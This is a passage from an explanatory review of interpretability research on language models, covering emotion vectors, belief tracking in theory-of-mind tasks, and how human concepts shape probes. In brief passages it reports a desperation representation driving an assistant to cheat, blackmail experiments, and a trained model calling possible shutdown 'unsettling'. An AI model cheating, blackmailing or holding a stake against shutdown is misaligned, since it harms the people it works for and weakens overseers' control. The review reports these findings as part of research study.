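|---|---|---|
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
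| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the map is therefore already in the word embeddings, because stories about fear contain different words from stories about joy, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Earlier research on simpler word vectors also found valence among the leading components, but not arousal. The human-like arrangement mostly reflects how people use words, so it is weak evidence of anything like human emotional processing. Arousal is an exception that the model's layers have to compute, perhaps because it depends more on context.

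Arousal is also less dependable than valence. Hollowell found it on the second component only in the later layers, and only when analysing all 171 emotions, and so did not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) repeated the extraction on two smaller open models, Gemma and Apertus, with far fewer stories. Each model processed one set of stories it had written and one set the other had written. Valence was clear in every case, but the strength of arousal depended on which model had written the stories. Gemma's stories gave arousal correlations nearly twice as high as Apertus's when processed by one model and more than twice as high when processed by the other.

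Sun and colleagues used short labelled texts instead of stories, and 27 emotions instead of 171. In Llama 3.1, a single component captured valence well, but capturing arousal well needed a combination of several. Hollowell showed that the smaller number of emotions could explain why no single component was enough for arousal. Gemma's typical correlation for arousal dropped from 0.67 to 0.43 when random sets of 27 emotions replaced the full list.

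In October, Hollowell extended the comparison to six Gemma 2 models, with a base version and an assistant version at each of three sizes. These are the correlations between the first two components and ratings of the emotion words:

| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, September | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
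| Hollowell, October | Six Gemma 2 models | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.72–0.76 | 0.17–0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79–0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The numbers are not strictly comparable because the last three rows give the best result the researchers found, while the others use a layer fixed in advance. Sun and colleagues also scored this test against the model's own ratings of the words. Still, every study finds valence, while the results for arousal vary with the texts, the list of emotions and the layer.

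The October study also tested whether the models share more than these two dimensions. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's using four fifths of the emotions, then applied it to the rest. In every pair of models, the mapped vector for a typical left-out emotion was closer to the second model's vector for that emotion than to its vector for any of the other 170. Training a model as an assistant changed the arrangement of its emotion vectors very little, so the arrangement comes mainly from learning to predict text.

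Models with the same map of emotions can form it at different depths. Van der Ben and colleagues report that valence in Gemma-4-E4B was strongest in the first half of the network and then faded, while in Apertus it was almost absent until halfway through. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured how well a classifier could distinguish emotions using a model's activity, then compared the resulting layout with human ratings. The layout and ratings agreed significantly in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. The layout was slightly curved, like a V with neutral at the bottom, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense.

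Two findings limit what researchers can infer from a single vector. Hollowell notes that *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of twelve models, showed that seemingly minor choices in the extraction can reduce agreement between studies almost to zero. Hollowell also looked up the single token in 47,274 documents at which each of the 171 vectors was most active, and 90 of these tokens were numerals, punctuation, spaces or words like "the". The surrounding passages were generally emotional, so the vectors are useful for finding emotional text but not for locating the emotion within it.

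At these extremes, many of the 171 vectors also stopped being distinct. Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear peaked in largely the same places, often where a text mentioned bodily signs such as a racing heart. The method produces one vector per word, so "frightened", "scared" and "unnerved" each get their own, whether or not the model makes much use of the difference.

The replications on open models mostly study encoding. Hollowell did not steer either set of Gemma models, and van der Ben and colleagues leave steering to future work. Sun and colleagues steered three open models and found that moving along the valence direction made the generated text more positive or negative. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports causal effects that carry over between text and images, though only for six basic emotions. Nobody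 seems to have repeated the blackmail and cheating experiments on an open model.

### Emotions that models recognise badly

Understanding other people's emotions usually feels effortless, but people do not do especially well on tests of it. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81 percent on five standard tests, compared with 56 percent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

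All six models are now old, so this advantage is not new. Written questions suit a system trained on an enormous amount of writing about feelings, and some of the questions may have been in its training data. The scores measure only performance, so we can't tell from them whether the models used anything like the emotion vectors to answer.

Models did much worse at naming the emotion in a short text. Choi and Weber asked them to label Reddit comments with one of 27 emotions or "neutral", and Gemma-2-9B chose the right label about 19 percent of the time. Classifiers trained on its activity could tell two emotions apart with an average accuracy of over 90 percent at every layer. These accuracies are not directly comparable, because the classifiers chose between two options rather than 28 and the researchers trained and tested them only on comments that Gemma had labelled correctly. The gap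 is therefore only limited evidence of another case in which a model encodes information that it fails to use.

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) asked seven models to choose from six emotion labels for nearly 10,000 texts whose writers had named their own emotion. Average F1 scores were between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but only 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise. Disgust is vivid, old in evolutionary terms and on most lists of basic emotions, so its salience to people would have been a poor guide to how well the models identified it.

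To find the cause, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activity into features, then ablated these to see which affected the answer. Fear depended on a few features with strong effects, while disgust depended on more features with weaker effects. Some of the disgust features also affected anger. When the researchers copied disgust features from one text into the processing of another, the answer often changed to anger.

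Models may have trouble recognising disgust because their representation of it is weak and scattered. Surprise had a compact set of strong features, much like fear, but was still the emotion that models recognised worst. Shu and colleagues point out that the features for surprise tend to be active together with those for joy. Strengthening the disgust features raised the F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and left most other emotions unaffected. Strengthening the surprise features made the models worse at recognising almost every emotion, because they began to classify text as surprise when the writer had reported something else.

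Part of the problem with disgust is the test. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the average score for disgust to about 0.55 without changing the models' features, so the models had lacked some guidance about where these writers drew the line between disgust and anger. The examples helped much less with surprise. Shu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human annotators also struggled with surprise and often found disgust and anger in the same text. Someone disgusted by a cruel act may well be angry too, and a test that accepts only one label will count a reasonable answer as wrong. For disgust and surprise, what people find hard to label is a better guide to the models' errors than what people find striking.

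### Concepts and feelings

None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues distinguish the concept of an emotion from the behaviour that expresses it, its basis in the brain, the bodily changes that go with it and the experience of having it. Their evidence is about the concept and the behaviour. They say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion and that internal representations of the emotion concept help cause this behaviour. They add that these functional emotions may work very differently from human emotions and don't imply any subjective experience.

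The vectors are weak evidence that the model is in the emotional states they represent. The "afraid" vector is active when a character in a story is frightened, when a user is frightened, and when the assistant's reply is about to express alarm. A novelist also needs a concept of terror to write a frightened character, but doesn't have to be afraid while writing. Unlike the novelist's character, though, the assistant is a character through which the model acts, so if a representation of desperation makes the assistant cheat, the cheating has real consequences even if nobody is desperate.

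How much emotion a model expresses is a poor guide even to its concepts of emotion. The base version of Gemma 2 27B is not a chatbot and has no personality to express, but it has nearly the same map of emotions as the version trained as an assistant. Training can change the amount of emotion a model expresses considerably more. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) used an AI system to provoke models over as many as twenty turns, for instance by repeatedly changing what it asked for. Hollowell reports that in this work the base versions of three model families were about equally prone to express distress, and that training as an assistant made Gemma more prone to it.

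Training also changes what a model reports about its own feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues asked two versions of Sonnet 4.5 how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop running them. The version without assistant training replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The fully trained version found something "unsettling" in the idea, and its "brooding" vector was more active. The statement and the internal activity changed together, so the answer was not arbitrary. But both result from the training that shaped the character, and both would look the same whether or not the model experienced anything.

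Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, whose work Hollowell also describes, found the closest thing to an internal signal about the model's own situation. They derived a direction from the rewards that models received in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and it aligned almost exactly with the valence axis of emotion vectors (R² = 0.948). The direction was partly present before this training. Models apparently represent how well they are doing at a task by reusing a distinction, learned from human writing, between things going well and things going badly. Han and colleagues call the direction a "functional welfare" axis. As with functional emotions, the word "functional" leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

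## Internal representations of other people's beliefs

A reader often needs to know what a character believes, as well as what they feel, to predict what they will do next, and the belief may be false. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people "theory of mind". Most adults use it without noticing, so when a chatbot correctly describes someone's false belief, it is natural to assume that it has something like the human ability.

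### The Sally-Anne task

In the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

The task is informative because Sally is wrong. If she had seen the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. Because she didn't, that strategy gives the wrong answer, "the box", and a child who says "the basket" seems to be keeping Sally's view of the world separate from their own. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced false-belief tasks of this kind in 1983, and children typically begin to pass them between the ages of four and six. This inference is disputed even for children. Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that psychologists should abandon the task as a test of theory of mind, partly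 because passing it also requires other abilities, such as remembering two locations and holding back the marble's real one.

### From six-year-olds to transparent bags

The dispute about language models began with tests of their behaviour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski gave them forty false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to such tasks that removed the false belief. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly concludes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, which makes the question easier for people, but GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the belief had changed.

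In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them at understanding irony. They also found that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the tasks. In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a search program to build stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things. On these stories, accuracy fell as low as 9 percent for GPT-4o and 0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. The program looks for stories that models get wrong, so these figures are little evidence of how often models fail on ordinary stories. The study attributes some of the failures to poor tracking of what is where, which would be an auxiliary factor rather than a lack of theory of mind.

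The evidence as of late 2026 is still mixed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that leading models match people on many standard tests, that small changes to the tests can still cause mistakes, and that a model which correctly says what someone thinks doesn't always act accordingly. *EnactToM* (2026) measured this last gap in cooperative tasks and found that several models were much better at answering questions about what a partner knew than at completing tasks that depended on it.

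Tasks that use pictures are harder still for models. In the Director Task, a participant follows instructions from someone who can't see all the objects, and makes an egocentric error by choosing one hidden from that person. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine leading vision-language models made this error in 78 percent of trials when they answered without written reasoning. Several did much better with it. The models that performed most like adults on this task were not the most adult-like on a second one, which involved reading intentions into moving triangles.

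### How far word statistics go

A model might pass a false-belief task without working out what anyone believes. It may only have learned that when a character doesn't see an object being moved, the next sentence usually mentions the old location. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested how much of people's behaviour such patterns could explain in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). They gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which one person puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. Each passage ends in an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations.

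In 14 of the 41 models, the first person's absence clearly shifted these probabilities towards the old location. The best models favoured the right location 74.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 56.4 percent and 50 percent for guessing. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 8 percentage points to accuracy. The 613 people in the comparison group, who read one passage each, were right 82.7 percent of the time.

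Trott and colleagues then asked whether a model's probabilities could fully account for people's answers. If people relied only on the same patterns in language as the model, knowing whether John saw the move should not improve a prediction of their answers that already uses the model's probabilities. It improved the prediction for all 41 models.

Both people and models chose the old location more often when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This may be because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be false. The effect on people was close to the median effect on the models, so language statistics could account for people's response to "thinks", but not for most of their response to what John saw.

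That conclusion depends on how well these models capture the statistics. The largest in the main analysis had about 32 billion weights, and the study left out the leading closed models. Since bigger models did better, a stronger one might find patterns in the same text that these missed.

### Decoding a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They trained some linear probes to read whether the statement was true and others to read whether Noor would think so.

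Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but they were over 80 percent accurate on a group in the middle layers. This is stronger evidence than many probe results. Noor agrees with a true statement if she saw the swap and disagrees if she didn't, so neither the truth of the statement nor what she saw predicts her opinion by itself. A linear probe can't combine two separate signals in this way, which suggests that the model had already combined them.

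Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative attention heads to test whether the models use this information. The table shows what percentage of questions about beliefs the models answered correctly and how often they got both versions of a story right.

| Model | Steering | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Towards "the character thinks so" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
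| Mistral-7B | Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | Towards "the character thinks so, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Towards "the character thinks so, but it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction that predicted the character's belief had almost no effect when the researchers used it alone. Mistral improved when they also pushed against its representation of reality, possibly because its own knowledge of the facts had been overriding the character's view. The last column matters most, because a model can score higher on false-belief questions by naming the outdated option more often. That accounts for nearly all of DeepSeek's gain, whereas Mistral got much better at telling the two versions apart.

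Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to more models. Probes for a character's belief worked better in larger models and in fine-tuned models. But rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could make these probes work less well, while representations of what was actually true stayed fairly stable. An earlier workshop paper from the group, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024), found the same sensitivity even to prompt changes that should have helped.

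In the counting experiments, probes could often recover the right number while the model gave a wrong answer. When a prompt's wording disturbs the representation of a belief, however, the model may fail before it chooses an answer. Ullman's altered tasks might sometimes cause failures in this way, though nobody has matched failures on those tasks to disturbed representations case by case.

### Pointers and a shared slot

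*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B and two other models work out what a character believes, which a probe can't show. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. The model marks each person, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. To answer the question, it uses the marks for Carla and her container to find the mark for the right drink, then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

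Patching separated the two steps. The researchers took activity at the last token from another story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned, and inserted it into the story about beer and coffee. In late layers this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". In middle layers it changed the answer to "beer", which was not the answer to either story. At that depth, the model had encoded "the first drink" but had not yet retrieved its name, so it retrieved the first drink in the story it was reading. The pattern held in all 80 stories tested, although the researchers had selected stories that the model answered correctly.

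Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked where a language model separates a person's belief from the truth. Each prompt states, in either order, that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, then ends with "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They searched for a few dimensions of the model's activity that control the colour in the answer, meaning that copying their values from a prompt about a different colour changes the answer to that colour.

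The dimensions that Steele and colleagues found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 percent of their original effect in three models. The researchers call these dimensions a value slot, which holds a colour but no label for whether the colour is believed or real. In one of the models, however, a linear probe at the colour words separated believed from real colours perfectly.

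The distinction affects the answer only at the end of the question. When the researchers copied a different set of dimensions there, taken from a prompt about someone's belief about another object, the model answered "blue" instead of "red". The colour of the other object never appeared in the answer. These dimensions, which the researchers call a router, therefore select one of the colours already in the story. A separate router handles questions about reality. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96 percent to 0, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 percent to 2.

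The evidence comes from a few sentence patterns and models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models also use the same slot and a shared router for fiction, hypothetical situations and statements about other times. The mechanism would then separate what is real from anything that isn't, with other people's beliefs as one case.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

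Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested directly whether models process beliefs differently from other outdated information. As a control, they used a task from developmental psychology about a photograph, which can be out of date like a belief but doesn't require thinking about minds to understand. Deborah Zaitchik, who described the photograph task in 1990, reported that preschoolers have trouble with it too. Sahin and colleagues added a third version in Python code.

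| Task | Outdated version | Updated version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Someone then photographs it. | Where does the photograph show it? |
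| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | `b = a`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | What is `b[1]`? |

For both stories, the answer is Elm Avenue in the outdated version and Juniper Lane in the updated one. In the Python example, the list `a` starts as D, R, 8, G, X, D. Python counts from zero, so `a[1]` is R. Calling `a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its R when `a[1]` changes to S. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b[1]` also becomes S.

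The researchers wanted to find attention heads that carry the fact that a belief is outdated, as opposed to heads that carry the answer. They therefore used pairs of prompts with the same answer. Suppose that in one prompt the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. In the other it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it. Alice would go to Elm Avenue in both. The researchers copied one head's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. If the head carries "Elm Avenue", nothing should change. If it carries "outdated", the model should shift towards the truck's original location in the second prompt, which is Juniper Lane. The size of the shift is

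s = [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] after patching − [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] before patching

where L is the score that the model's output step gives to a location.

Sahin and colleagues measured this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, giving a profile of 1,920 numbers for each task. They made similar profiles from pairs in which only the answer changed and from pairs in which both changed. Heads that respond to outdatedness were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that retrieve the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the two belief profiles almost perfectly predicted the profile for pairs in which both things changed (r = 0.98).

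The profiles for outdatedness were similar across the three tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and Python, 0.85 between photographs and Python, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. Few people would expect a story about Alice to have more in common with a Python list than with a story about a photograph of the same truck. But most heads have little effect on any of the tasks, so these correlations mainly reflect a few strong heads and could miss a weaker head that responds only to beliefs.

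The researchers next tested whether the tasks share a signal as well as a location. For 22 of the heads that respond to outdated beliefs, they computed the average difference in output between outdated and updated prompts for each task. They then used these differences as directions for steering the heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. Relative to random directions of the same length, directions from belief prompts moved the answer by 20.9 points on the model's output scale, those from photograph prompts by 23.2, and those from Python prompts by 15.6.

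Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, the belief directions had 68 percent of the effect of the photograph directions, and the Python directions had 23 percent. On Python prompts, the belief directions had 36 percent of the effect of the Python directions, and the photograph directions had 39 percent. The heads evidently share a signal for outdated information but also carry something specific to each task. Steering all 22 heads at once wouldn't reveal whether a few respond only to beliefs.

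### Outdated or just mentioned first

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the first location in the text. The shared signal might therefore represent "first location" rather than "outdated". Sahin and colleagues checked this in Python by adding comments to the code so that the right answer was at the same position in both versions. Patching kept about 90 percent or more of its effect.

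This control fixes the position of the answer, but the old value still comes before the new one in the text. Another test partly addresses this by asking about a list element that nobody had changed. The answer and its position were then the same for a copied list and a renamed one, but the heads' outputs still differed somewhat. Steele and colleagues randomized the order of belief and reality, so order can't explain the separation they found.

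Sahin and colleagues also examined how the signal affects the answer. When they added the difference between false-belief and true-belief activity just before the last group of retrieval heads, those heads attended more to the truck's old location, and when they subtracted it, the heads attended more to the new one. This resembles the pointer that Prakash and colleagues found. The answers changed less than the attention did. Adding the difference made the model give the outdated location in 31 percent of true-belief stories, while subtracting it made the model give the current location in only 5 percent of false-belief stories. The signal probably affects the answer by other routes too, or the model has other information about what Alice saw. The researchers repeated part of the patching on a second model, Gemma-2-27B, with similar results, but steered only Qwen.

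### Signs of something specific to beliefs

One result seems to point the other way. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments. In one type of prompt it used, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the language model has to answer either what James believes or where the final really is. When the system removed a single attention head from Pythia-1B, a small open model, accuracy on questions about people's beliefs fell from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on questions about the facts fell only from 78 to 71 percent.

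This could be a head for beliefs, or it could be a head that copies information from the prompt. The prompt contains James's answer, while the model has to recall the true answer from training. A copying head would produce the same result if the information came from a misprinted poster instead of a person, so replacing James with the poster would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence for specialised machinery is better in people. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the brain, responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also reflects which situation a person has in mind, but not whether the person is right. The heads in Qwen show nearly the opposite pattern. They respond to whether a record matches the world, and much less to what the record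 contains or whether it is someone's belief.

The comparison is loose. Imaging measures how active a region is during a task, while patching measures how a component's output affects the answer. A person could have a region devoted to thinking about minds and also use a general mechanism for outdated information, and the imaging contrast would mostly show the region. Some researchers also question whether false beliefs and false photographs are equally demanding. If they aren't, part of the contrast may reflect working memory.

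### Whether this counts as theory of mind

Sceptics can take the shared mechanism as proof that the model has no theory of mind, only a general way to handle outdated records that happens to be enough for the Sally-Anne task. A child who passes has usually spent years in pretend play, shared attention and conversations about what people want, so a correct answer is a sign of a wider understanding of other people. A model may answer correctly with little more than the mechanism for outdated records.

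The alternative is that theory of mind is not, or need not be, a separate faculty. To work out where Sally will look, a system has to keep her outdated belief separate from the current facts and use the right one. Qwen does both, and its use of the same attention heads for Python lists is no reason to deny this. Denying it only because people have a special brain region would be mechanistic chauvinism.

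The sceptics' argument fails if it rests on generality alone, since a general mechanism could support a real understanding of beliefs if it handled everything that beliefs involve. The experiments have hardly tested this, because they used situations in which a belief stays the same, like a photograph. But Alice might hear from a friend that the truck has moved, or believe a lie about it. She also has goals that affect what she does with the information, and she can have beliefs about what Bob believes. For now, success on a false-belief task is good evidence that a model can track an outdated record, but weak evidence that it can handle these other aspects of belief.

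Sahin and colleagues say their results don't rule out circuits specific to beliefs, and that the regular structure of their stories may allow strategies that would fail elsewhere. They propose testing the same heads on repeated updates, false messages and nested beliefs. Steele and colleagues found preliminary evidence on nested beliefs. In the models where they could test it, a question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks used the ordinary value slot but had its own router. If this holds more widely, models reuse the same storage and add something new for each level of belief.

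A further test is whether a model acts on what it encodes about others' beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use this information only when a prompt looks like a theory-of-mind problem. This would explain why a model can state what a partner knows and then fail to act on it. It would also explain the transparent bag, where the prompt looks like a false-belief task and the model gives a false-belief answer. Researchers could test this by editing a model's representation of another player's belief during a game of Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and checking whether the model's moves change. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no one who has tried it.

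## How interpretability methods depend on human concepts

Researchers who look for beliefs or emotions inside a language model start with a concept that people already have. What stands out to people therefore affects the findings before any experiment begins, because researchers choose the concept and write examples with and without it. It also affects how they name what they find.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that many methods besides linear probes need the concept specified in advance. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, builds a direction from a user's examples and measures how sensitive the model is to it. Network Dissection compares the units of an image network with a fixed list of objects, parts, materials and colours. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers usually judge their features by whether people can name them.

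The choice of examples matters even after someone has chosen the concept. Researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activity on examples without a behaviour from its average activity on examples with it. This always produces a vector, even if the model doesn't represent the distinction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors made with seven types of prompt in Llama 2, using 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's conduct and personality. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the prompts, yet worked about equally well overall, so several different vectors could be labelled with the same behaviour. Steering was less reliable when activity on examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the vector, and Braun suggests that a single direction describes such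 behaviours badly.

Researchers can also choose a name that goes beyond the evidence. In the experiments on repeated apples, the researcher called the probe's output a count, although the output might have reflected position.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

The board game Othello gives an unusually clear example of a wrong label, because researchers know exactly what there is to represent. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc changes the colour of any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can alter distant squares.

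In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6", never a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Another copy, trained without the games that open with C5, made illegal predictions 0.02 percent of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

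Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent on a network with random weights. Probes made from small neural networks were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers edited the model's activity until these probes' readings matched a different board, its predicted moves were legal on the new board. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

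Neel Nanda found a linear form a few months later. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that seemed to change its meaning with every move. It responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 when black was to play, and to the opposite colours when white was to play. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

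This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. Colour depends on ownership and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
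| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

This relationship is an exclusive-or: a disc is black if it belongs to the player to move or it is white's turn, but not both. A linear probe can't compute that. Suppose the model encodes ownership as o, which is 1 for the player to move and −1 for the opponent, and the turn as t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe calculates ao + bt + c and must give a positive result for black discs and a negative one for white discs. The two black rows require

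a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. The two white rows require

−a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0

Adding these gives c < 0, so no choice of a, b and c works. A non-linear probe can itself calculate the exclusive-or, and Nanda suspects that the successful colour probes did this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the different probes and labels. These are the results at the best layer for each:

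| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The 75 percent is about what one would expect from a probe that can't read colour. Roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three quarters of the time. As another check, Nanda trained a linear colour probe only on positions with the same player to move. In those positions ownership determines colour, and the probe was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once Nanda reversed its output.

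The model uses this representation to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in the representation by adding a single direction to the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 if its predictions had not changed.

Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". But "mine" and "theirs" are familiar human concepts, and Othello players use them too. The first researchers had labelled the pieces by colour, as a spectator would. If they had tried only linear probes, they might have reported that the model barely represents the board.

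Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had correctly predicted that the non-linear probe was working from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, had expected a truly non-linear one.

The better labels still don't describe everything in the model. The model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which Nanda and colleagues had not expected, and subtracting the direction that encodes these flips changes its predictions. Late in the game, it often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so it may have a second way of finding them that doesn't need the full board.

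### A search without labels

Researchers can try to avoid choosing labels by searching for a pattern that the concept ought to have. Burns and colleagues did this for knowledge, with a method called contrast-consistent search. It makes two versions of a question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Nobody gives it the right answers. Instead, training minimises

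(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which discourages the probe from assigning 50 percent to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 whenever a question has an even number of words, and do the reverse whenever the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would then always be zero, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on whether cats are mammals. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

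The researchers' experiments show that training can find the wrong feature. Using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, they tested whether contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods could classify film reviews as positive or negative. The methods did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by their last word. Many of the contrast-consistent probes did the same, depending on the random numbers that training started from.

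A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When each prompt mentioned what someone named Alice thought of the review, all three methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general position without stating her answers. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on the questions her position affected.

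The model still represented the review's sentiment. A plot of its activity showed two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, and smaller groups for positive and negative reviews within them. The methods had picked the most prominent difference. Even without labels, the results depended on human choices, because the researchers' prompts affected which difference was most prominent. Someone also has to decide that the result counts as "knowledge", and the method compares its output with known answers even to work out which side of the division means "true".

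### Concepts without a human counterpart

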